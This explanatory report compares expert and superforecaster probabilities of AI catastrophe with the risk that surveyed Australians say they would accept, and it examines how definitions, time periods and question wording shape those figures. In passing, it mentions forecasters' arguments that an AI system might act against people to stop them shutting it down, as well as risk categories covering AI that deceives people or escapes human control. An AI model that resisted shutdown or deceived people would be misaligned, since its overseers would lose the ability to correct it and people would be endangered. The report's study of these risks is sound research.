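# Expert forecasts of AI catastrophe and the risk the public will accept

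## What is being compared when a forecast is set beside risk tolerance?

In the 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA), 94% of the 933 Australians surveyed said they expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, compared that expectation with expert forecasts of catastrophe and estimated the risk from AI at 4,000 or more times the aviation level.

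An AI catastrophe here means an event in which AI kills a large part of humanity, causes its extinction, or permanently takes away its control over its own future. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that runs forecasting tournaments, collected the arguments that forecasters exchanged about such events in 2022. Some thought AI could bring about biological or nuclear attacks, or that an AI system might act against people to keep them from shutting it down. Others answered that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, that millions of people live in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. Nothing on this scale has happened, so nobody can calculate a rate from past accidents, as one can for airliners. Researchers instead have to ask people how likely such an event is and, separately, how much risk of it would be acceptable.

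### Likelihood and acceptability

An expert forecast is a probability that a specialist or a tested forecaster gives for a defined event by a defined date. It is a claim about the world, so its calibration can in principle be tested. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of a hundred events, about ten of them should happen. A single outcome is only weak evidence of whether a 5% forecast of AI catastrophe was sound, and nobody would be alive to score the forecast after an extinction. But researchers can score the same person on questions that resolve sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute said in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that it would compare its participants' accuracy on questions about 2024, 2030 and 2050 as those dates pass.

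Risk tolerance is the highest level of risk that a person would accept, given what that person gets in return. No later event can show that it was mistaken, though it may be inconsistent or rest on a misreading of the numbers. It depends on how much someone values the lives at stake, on what AI offers, and on whether the same benefits could come later or more safely. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, a paper on British safety regulation, starts from the same idea, that people balance safety against the benefits they would otherwise forgo. When SARA's researchers asked respondents about a trade of this kind, about half said they would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for an end to climate change and 20 more years of life. A different offer might change their answers even if they learned nothing new about AI.

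Two people who agree that the chance of catastrophe is 5% can still disagree about whether to go ahead, and people who agree on a limit of one in a million can disagree about whether AI exceeds it.

The probability of catastrophe also depends on what people do. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a study in which 272 AI experts gave anonymous judgements over three rounds. The researchers counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Assuming no action to reduce risk over the next five years, the experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were more than 10% likely to lead to such an outcome. Assuming pragmatic countermeasures, they thought this of only 5. Judging whether a course of action is tolerable requires a forecast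 for that course of action, but headline probabilities are often given without their assumptions.

### Four judgements

Experts and the public can each judge how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much risk is acceptable. Writers on AI risk often fail to distinguish these four judgements.

Experts' probability estimates are the best known because researchers have asked for them most often. Usable estimates from the public are harder to find. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports that 25% of Australians believe AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next twenty years. That 25% is a share of respondents, and it could include both people who think the chance is one in a thousand and people who think it is one in two. It therefore can't be compared directly with an expert's probability estimate of 5%.

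SARA's aviation question was meant to measure the public's tolerance. Experts' own tolerance is the judgement with the least evidence. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) points out that most earlier surveys of AI researchers asked them for predictions. The paper's own survey, which 4,260 researchers answered in mid-2024, comes closer to measuring tolerance. In it, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. The comparison is loose, since one sample was global and the other national, and only about 5% of the researchers invited completed the survey. The answers also don't show how much risk people would accept, because someone may think AI worthwhile at today's level of risk and still refuse it at twice that level. Neil Thompson,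 a co-author of the Queensland study, went further, saying that people in nuclear power or aviation would consider risks as high as those in its findings intolerable, but that is one expert's view.

A comparison of experts with the public can use any pairing across these four, and the choice of pair can change which group looks more worried. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026 that asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the public 35%, which makes the public look less worried. But O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of researchers said AI's risks outweigh its benefits, against 28% of the British public, which makes the public look more worried. These results don't conflict, because the first concerns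 the likelihood of harm and the second concerns the balance of good and harm.

SARA compares experts' probabilities with the public's tolerance, so the two sides differ both in who was asked and in what they were asked. An expert's forecast of a 2% chance of catastrophe is consistent with a citizen's wish for aviation-grade safety, and one person could hold both views. The gap is between the risk that experts think exists and the risk that the public would permit, so it would remain even if every Australian adopted the experts' forecast.

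### Catastrophe, extinction and existential risk

Researchers in this field define a catastrophe as an event that kills a very large number of people, but each group sets its own threshold. Some definitions, such as the Queensland study's, also include financial or political collapse. Hadshar drew her material from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a surviving population below 5,000. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that perhaps nothing in recorded history would meet the threshold for catastrophe. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades.

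Surveys usually describe existential risk as the risk of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", the wording used in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). This category only partly overlaps with catastrophe. A plague that killed a tenth of humanity would be a catastrophe by the XPT's definition, but it would not be existential if the survivors recovered. A permanent loss of control to AI systems could be existential even if few people died.

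The XPT forecasts show how much the choice of event matters. The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and of extinction through AI at 0.38%, while the median AI expert gave 12% and 3%. Many XPT participants were superforecasters, who have a measured record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments but are usually not specialists in the subject at hand. Good Judgment Inc. maintains the pool of superforecasters and recruits some of them from the best performers in an open online tournament on geopolitics (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

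The experts' estimate is almost six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. The two groups would seem nearly to agree, however, if a journalist compared the superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe with the experts' 3% for extinction. Testing a forecast of extinction against a limit that people set with a million deaths in mind would be a similar mistake, because the mismatched definitions alone would create a gap or hide one.

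### From a century to a year

Forecasts of AI catastrophe usually give a cumulative probability for a whole period, often the time until 2100. Safety standards usually apply to a single year or a single journey. Comparing them requires finding the annual probability that would produce the cumulative one.

Let *P* be the probability over the whole period, *n* the number of years and *p* the probability in each year. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − *p*. If *p* stays the same, the chance of getting through all *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and this must equal 1 − *P*. Solving for *p* gives:

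p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

A 5% forecast for the 75 years from 2025 to 2100 is equivalent to a constant annual risk of about 0.068%, or 1 in 1,460, because the 75th root of 0.95 is about 0.99932. Dividing 5% by 75 gives almost the same answer (1 in 1,500), but this shortcut becomes less accurate as the probability rises. For a cumulative probability of 50%, it gives 0.67% a year instead of the correct 0.92%.

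The formula needs a time period, and some well-known forecasts have none. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) quotes a median of 5% from the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for a version of the question with no deadline. Spread over 75 years, that 5% gives the annual risk of 1 in 1,460 above. Over 100 years it gives about 1 in 1,950, and the survey answers provide no basis for choosing between the two periods.

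The formula also assumes that the risk is the same every year, which XPT participants clearly did not believe. Applied to the superforecasters' 2.13% over the 78 years from 2022, it gives about 0.028% a year. But their median for catastrophe by 2030 was only 0.01%, or roughly 0.001% a year, and their median for 2050 was 0.73%. A constant rate therefore overstates the annual risk they expected before 2030 about twentyfold and somewhat understates the risk they expected from 2030 to 2050. The annual figure is an average over the century, so someone deciding about next year's AI systems should not treat it as a forecast for next year.

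### Individual risk, societal risk and expected deaths

Even when they cover the same period, a forecast and a safety standard may measure different things. Individual risk is one person's yearly chance of dying from a hazard. Societal risk is the chance that the hazard kills many people at once. Burnup and Smith, two industrial safety consultants, also call this group risk. Expected deaths are the average number of deaths across all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A 1% chance of 800 million deaths and a 99% chance of none gives 8 million expected deaths, even though the actual toll would be either 800 million or zero.

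Suppose a country of 10 million people faces two hazards. One causes a thousand separate accidents every year, each killing one person. The other has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million people together. Expected deaths are 1,000 a year for both hazards, and each citizen's individual risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, yet few people would regard the two as equivalent, because they differ in societal risk. British regulators hold that proper regulation has to address both individual risks and the concerns of society at large, according to official guidance quoted in *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*.

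For AI, the conversion between societal and individual risk depends on what share of humanity the event kills. If AI wiped out humanity, each person's risk would equal the probability of the event. If it killed a tenth of humanity at random, each person's risk would be a tenth of that probability, so an annual chance of 1 in 1,460 for the event would become 1 in 14,600 for each person. The aviation figure Noetel uses, a 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight, is an individual risk for people who chose to board, whereas expert forecasts of catastrophe describe a societal risk.

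### Tolerance and priority

Researchers also ask how high AI risk ranks among the problems that deserve attention. This measures priority, which is different from the level of risk people will tolerate. In SARA, for instance, 72% wanted government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation, which gives a direction for policy but no maximum acceptable risk.

Kestin and Soares asked about probability and priority separately, in a poll at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Before the talk, 57% of the 89 people whose answers they could match put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 40% or more, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. So at least a third of them considered the risk a global priority while putting the chance below 40%. The percentages can't stand for any wider public,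 because the audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Neither set of answers shows what probability anyone in the room would accept.

The priority people give a risk also depends on how much others are already doing about it. XPT superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 almost twice as likely as an AI one, at 4% against 2.13%. But when the organisers asked them to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks, they gave AI the largest share. They put nuclear risk ahead only in the survey after the tournament, when they had to divide $50 billion in an imagined world with no existing efforts. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin. If a foundation doubled its grants, the best use of the next dollar might well change, but people would have no reason to change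 how much risk of an AI catastrophe they tolerate.

The same distinction applies to a finding that O'Donovan and colleagues put at the front of their paper. They asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% who named malicious use. Another 4% named alignment and control, which they counted separately. They treat the 3% as a corrective to what they see as an excessive focus on speculative dangers, and it is one as far as researchers' greatest worries are concerned. But the question allowed only one answer, and a researcher who wrote "misinformation" may also give extinction a 5% chance and think that risk far too high to accept.

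## What probabilities do experts give, and how are they obtained?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has run four surveys since 2016 asking AI researchers how likely AI is to lead to human extinction or something comparably bad. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) paid people to make forecasts and argue with one another for several months. The Queensland researchers collected anonymous judgements from specialists in three rounds. The probabilities from these and similar exercises range from 0.01% to 70%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the event and end date being forecast, and some from differences in who answered.

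### The AI Impacts surveys

According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 researchers answered the third survey in October 2023. The organisers had written individually to around 20,000 people, everyone they could contact who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. The response rate was 15%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people who worry about extinction would have no special reason to reply. To get more replies, AI Impacts paid respondents about $50 each, with no extra money for better forecasts.

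Everyone who completed the survey gave a probability for the worst outcomes twice. One question concerned high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked how likely its effects were to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer was 5%. The other question came in three versions, which AI Impacts assigned at random:

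- The general version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. It had no deadline. Kestin and Soares give a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, from 1,321 answers.
- The dated version added the words "within the next 100 years". Its median was also 5%, and its mean was 14.4%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, reports that mean as a risk of extinction, although the question covered disempowerment too.
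- The loss-of-control version asked about the same outcome, but only where it came from human inability to control advanced AI systems. Its median was 10%.

The wording of the question evidently affects these answers. The loss-of-control version had the higher median, which should not happen because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction.

The mean is three times the median in the general version because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Suppose ten people answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.4%, close to the survey's own figures, and the last two people account for almost three quarters of the total. The median describes a researcher in the middle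 of the group and would be the same however high those two answers were, while the mean gives them full weight. Reporting the mean instead of the median therefore triples the figure given for "what AI researchers think".

AI Impacts ran the survey a fourth time in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The figures here come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general version of the extinction question was 10%, double the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18.3%, up from 16.2%.

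The mean suggests a smaller change of opinion than the doubling of the median does. People mostly answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few respondents near the middle choose the next round number up. AI Impacts also pooled the three versions, which gave 1,489 answers with a mean of 18.2%. Of these answers, 26% were 25% or higher and 51% were 10% or higher, so the pooled median would have fallen below 10% if two in every hundred respondents had answered 5% instead of 10%.

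The answers were also about 21 months old when they were published. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it samples from. It is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the result.

Respondents in the fourth survey expected powerful AI sooner than earlier respondents had. Their median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2042, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2059 in the one before. When AI Impacts instead asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the date was 2098, and AI Impacts has no clear explanation for the difference. Respondents were split on which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Many of the people who think AI has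 a one-in-ten chance of ending in disaster apparently do not want to slow it down.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

XPT participants spent months on the tournament, while an AI Impacts respondent spends perhaps a quarter of an hour on the whole survey. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or other dangers to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in July 2023.

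Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up entirely of superforecasters or entirely of specialists, discussed the questions and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers mixed the two groups so that superforecasters and specialists who disagreed had to deal with each other. Finally, participants read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. They wrote out their reasons throughout, exchanging millions of words.

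The organisers paid participants for staying to the end and for accurate forecasts on questions that would resolve within a few years. Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored that way, so the organisers also asked participants to predict what the others would forecast, and rewarded those who came closest. The idea is that someone who expects the others to think carefully will do best by thinking carefully too. The organisers also rewarded persuasive written explanations, to encourage participants to share what they knew instead of keeping it from their rivals.

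For an AI catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dead within five years), the median forecasts were:

| By the end of | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

For extinction through AI by 2100 they were 0.38% and 3%.

The two groups disagreed most about the near future. The experts' median forecast of an AI catastrophe was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but about seven times for 2050. The groups were closer on whether such a catastrophe would cause extinction. Dividing each group's extinction forecast by its catastrophe forecast gives a chance of about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. This calculation is rough because the medians come from separate questions, but it suggests that both groups expected most AI catastrophes to leave survivors. The superforecasters also put the chance of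 a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 9.05%, so AI accounted for a little under a quarter of the risk they saw.

The two groups still disagreed after months of paid argument. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute later recruited 22 people who were already known to disagree about AI. The worried participants, all specialists, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Because the institute picked people for their disagreement, these figures show the range of informed opinion but can't be used to estimate its centre.

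Writers who cite the tournament often leave out the superforecasters' numbers. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) mentions the tournament's forecast of "roughly a 3% chance" of extinction from AI this century, which is the AI experts' median.

### The Delphi study

The Queensland study is by Saeri and colleagues, including Michael Noetel, who also made the comparison between AI and aviation. They used the Delphi method, in which specialists answer anonymously, see the spread of everyone's answers and the reasons for them, and may then revise their own. Anonymity is supposed to stop people from deferring to the most senior member of the group. Seeing the reasons helps clear up disagreements that arise only because people read a definition differently.

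The 272 participants came from 37 countries. To qualify, a person needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to work on AI governance and risk. The researchers recruited them by direct invitation, through colleagues, and through a public application form. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

Participants judged 24 kinds of risk, from loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Each person rated only the kinds they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each risk. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. They did this once for a "business as usual" world, in which nobody adds new measures against AI risks, and once for a world in which governments and organisations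 make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The published probability of catastrophe is the average number of points they gave to the catastrophic level.

The researchers had first set the financial threshold for that top level at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion when a pilot test showed that some AI risks might already be causing more than $10 billion in damage a year.

Under business as usual, participants rated five risks as the most severe on average. They gave one of these, dangerous capabilities, a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). This category covers AI systems that can deceive people, design weapons or break into computers well enough to cause mass harm. The other four risks were cyberattacks and weapons (21.0%), the concentration of power (18.0%), false information (12.8%), and competition between developers or states (16.6%),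 which could lead them to release unsafe systems.

All 24 estimates were lower when the experts assumed pragmatic measures. The estimate for competition fell by 10 points to 7%, and that for misaligned AI by 8 points to 9%. The estimates were still 12% for dangerous capabilities, weapons and environmental harm, and 11% for unemployment and the concentration of power. No estimate fell below 5%. The researchers described these measures only briefly, so one participant may have imagined a few technical standards and another a strict licensing system. The study shows that specialists expect countermeasures to help, but not which ones a government should adopt.

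The 24 probabilities can't be added together. Under business as usual, they would total more than 200%. The categories overlap, since an epidemic that someone engineered with the help of AI could count both as a weapon and as a dangerous capability, and one disaster might well set off another. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe was.

The XPT's AI experts gave a 0.35% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, while the Delphi participants gave about sixty times that for dangerous capabilities alone. The most obvious reason is that the two studies defined catastrophe differently. The XPT's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, which is 800 times the Delphi study's threshold of one million deaths. The XPT also counted only deaths, whereas the Delphi definition could also be met by financial or political harm, so a cyberattack that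 destroyed $100 billion of value would qualify even if it killed no one.

Other differences also raise the Delphi figures. They are means, and the AI Impacts results show how far a few very high answers can lift a mean above a median. Participants rated their own specialities, and people often choose to work on a danger because it worries them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The Delphi participants also answered three years later, after much further progress in AI. The study provides no way to measure how much each of these differences matters.

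### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The effect of the definition is easier to see when the same people answer questions about events of very different sizes, as they do in the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP puts new sets of questions to a standing group of experts and superforecasters, and to members of the public. In the round reported in *Wave 2* (2025), the experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, and 58 superforecasters also answered.

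In the Forecasting Research Institute's round of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. For an AI catastrophe as the XPT defined it, the median expert gave 1% by 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. The same panel therefore gave the smaller event a probability 12 to 62 times as high by the same date.

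These answers are also roughly consistent with the Delphi figures. The median expert gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller kind of event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. A quarter of 62% is about 15%, within the 12.8% to 21.5% range that the Delphi participants gave for the five risks they rated most severe. The calculation is crude, because medians don't strictly multiply and because an event with 50 deaths would not have counted in the Delphi study. Still, it suggests that the low threshold accounts for most of the difference between the Delphi and tournament figures, and that the Delphi participants were less extreme than that comparison makes them look.

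The panel's forecasts for the larger event depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's probabilities of an AI catastrophe were:

| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
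| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute says rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold, which is true for the two later dates, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Forecasters explained that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some still thought it unlikely that 10% of people would die, because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI.

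The 10% that LEAP's experts gave for rapid progress can't be compared with the 12% that AI experts gave in the XPT to show that experts have become less worried since 2022. The XPT figure came from AI specialists who weren't asked to assume any particular pace of progress, whereas LEAP's experts include many economists and policy researchers.

The superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70% probability, higher than the experts did. Their low figures in the XPT therefore seem to reflect doubt that an AI disaster would grow large enough to kill hundreds of millions of people, rather than an assumption that AI is harmless.

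### What company leaders have said

The best-known numbers come from interviews, speeches and social media. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists 10–25% for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and 10–30% for Elon Musk, who founded xAI. Among researchers, it lists Yann LeCun below 0.01% and Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95%. These figures are second-hand, taken partly from Wikipedia and from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development.

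These figures are not forecasts in the same sense as the XPT and LEAP figures, because the speakers did not answer a common question. As the compilers point out, "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some broader disaster. A listener usually can't tell what period a speaker has in mind, or whether the speaker assumes that governments will step in. Amodei's 10–25% has no stated deadline in the list, so readers can't convert it into an annual risk.

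Some people who have worked at the leading companies have given more specific estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, estimated the risk of extinction over the next ten years at more than 10%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date.

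Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for helping develop the methods behind modern AI, was more tentative. He told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. These remarks show what some well-informed people will say in public. Averaging them wouldn't give the view of experts in general, because nobody drew a sample of experts and people with alarming numbers are more likely to make the news.

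The table below brings together the main figures.

| Source and date | Who answered | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024, as reported by Portfolio | AI researchers, from a sample of 1,580 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
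| XPT, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | Median 2.13% |
| XPT, 2022 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | Median 12% |
| XPT, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| XPT, 2022 | AI experts | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | AI risk specialists | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable political harm, from dangerous capabilities | By 2030 | Mean 21.5%, or 12% with pragmatic measures |
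| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP, mid-2026 | Experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP, mid-2026 | Experts | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | Median 62% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP, mid-2026 | Superforecasters | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | Median 70% |
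| Remark, listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Dario Amodei | "Doom", with no agreed definition | Not stated | 10–25% |
| Remark, listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Elon Musk | "Doom", with no agreed definition | Not stated | 10–30% |

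## How far can the experts' probabilities be trusted?

In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on numbers like these. They say a government owes people a justification when it restricts what they may do, and a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways: by counting similar past events, by deducing it from a model of how the world works, or by pointing to a record of good judgement. They think all three fail for extinction caused by AI. They do not object to such forecasts as research, or to companies using them for private decisions.

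### Counting past events

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of a crash from the records of similar drivers, a group that forecasters call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that in car insurance the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. For AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. They can't learn from any of these whether a company will build an AI system far more capable than people, or lose control of it, and those are the main things they are unsure about.

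Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that governments already have to judge other risks that have almost no precedent, such as nuclear escalation. She also cited forecasts of the war in Ukraine from Metaculus, the forecasting site where she worked. Forecasters there put the chance of a Russian invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021 and raised it to 70% by 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. Some news outlets were still predicting that Russia would not invade. This is a good example of what forecasters can do, but a poor test of the objection, because countries have often invaded their neighbours.

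The objection is weaker for smaller disasters. Many accidents have killed 50 people, so the LEAP panellists had precedents to start from when they considered an AI-driven event of that size. They had no comparable precedent for the death of a tenth of humanity.

### Deducing a probability from a model

Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact even though nobody has witnessed one. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and they use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often much larger ones should occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how large an asteroid would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. These methods work because asteroid impacts are purely physical. The chance of an AI catastrophe depends on what companies invent and how governments respond, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody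 has a comparable theory of either.

The researcher Joe Carlsmith modelled an AI catastrophe as six steps, all of which have to happen. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay entered in a prize competition, describes a survey in which 42 people with an interest in the subject estimated the probability of each step in a version of this model. The first step was that people would have strong incentives to build and use artificial general intelligence, and the fifth was that such systems would permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. The average answers for the six steps were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%. When asked directly for the overall probability, respondents gave an average of 23.2%.

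The two results are close enough to suggest that respondents were fairly consistent, but each of the six inputs was a guess. A model like this is more useful for finding where people disagree. The 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert gave the fifth step 75.9%, almost 19 points more than the whole group did. On every other step, the difference was under 7 points.

### Measuring a forecaster's skill

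Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good track record is reason enough to trust a probability the forecaster can't explain. They argue that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and that it is hard to tell from a track record whether a forecaster tends to exaggerate very small risks.

In one thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it. The second does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Each answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so the second forecaster is wrong on only one question in a hundred, and never by more than a percentage point. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score higher, a researcher would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes confident errors heavily.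 Under the Brier score, which uses the squared distance between forecast and outcome, the researcher would need about a trillion.

These enormous numbers come largely from the set-up, in which the two forecasters answer different questions and hardly any of the questions concern rare events. A researcher who suspected exaggeration would ask only about rare events. Suppose the cautious forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events that were really one-in-a-million. Almost certainly none would happen. If 1% had been right, the chance of seeing none would have been only about 5% (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). So researchers can detect exaggeration of small risks in any field with enough rare events to ask about. They can't do so for extinction through AI because, once again, there is no reference class from which to draw 300 comparable events.

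Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring rules push forecasts upwards. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so they argue that an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a number near the top of the plausible range. They acknowledge in a note, however, that the rule rewards reporting the average of the range. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should report about 5%. That is also the right number for calculating expected deaths, so the rule does not distort forecasts used for that purpose.

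### Refusing to give a number

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, agrees that the forecasts are probably not very reliable, but says policymakers can't avoid guessing. A government that decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully is betting on the size of its benefits and harms, whether or not anyone writes down a probability. Grace thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

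Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase existential risk. They favor policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. Hickman asks how much restrictions would increase the risk, and which range of estimates Narayanan and Kapoor mean. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, where it first appeared, argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. Englander also argued that policies should do well if the risk turns out to be high.

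Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside the possibility that forecasts are too low because they put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a political principle rather than a finding about forecasts, and someone else could put the burden on whoever creates the danger.

Grace's reply is also limited, because a decision to regulate implies that the risk is above some level, but not that it is 5% or any other exact figure. Writers also disagree about whether numbers at least communicate better than words. Hickman cites an exercise in which 23 NATO officers attached different probabilities to the same phrases. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with the example of Lina Khan, who as head of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They would have called that figure about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

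### How the wording changes the answers

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the version of the question (Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart). The XPT's organisers found that the way a question is asked can have a far larger effect. They showed one group examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's extinction estimates were nearly a million times lower. A change of that size would turn 5% into about one in 20 million.

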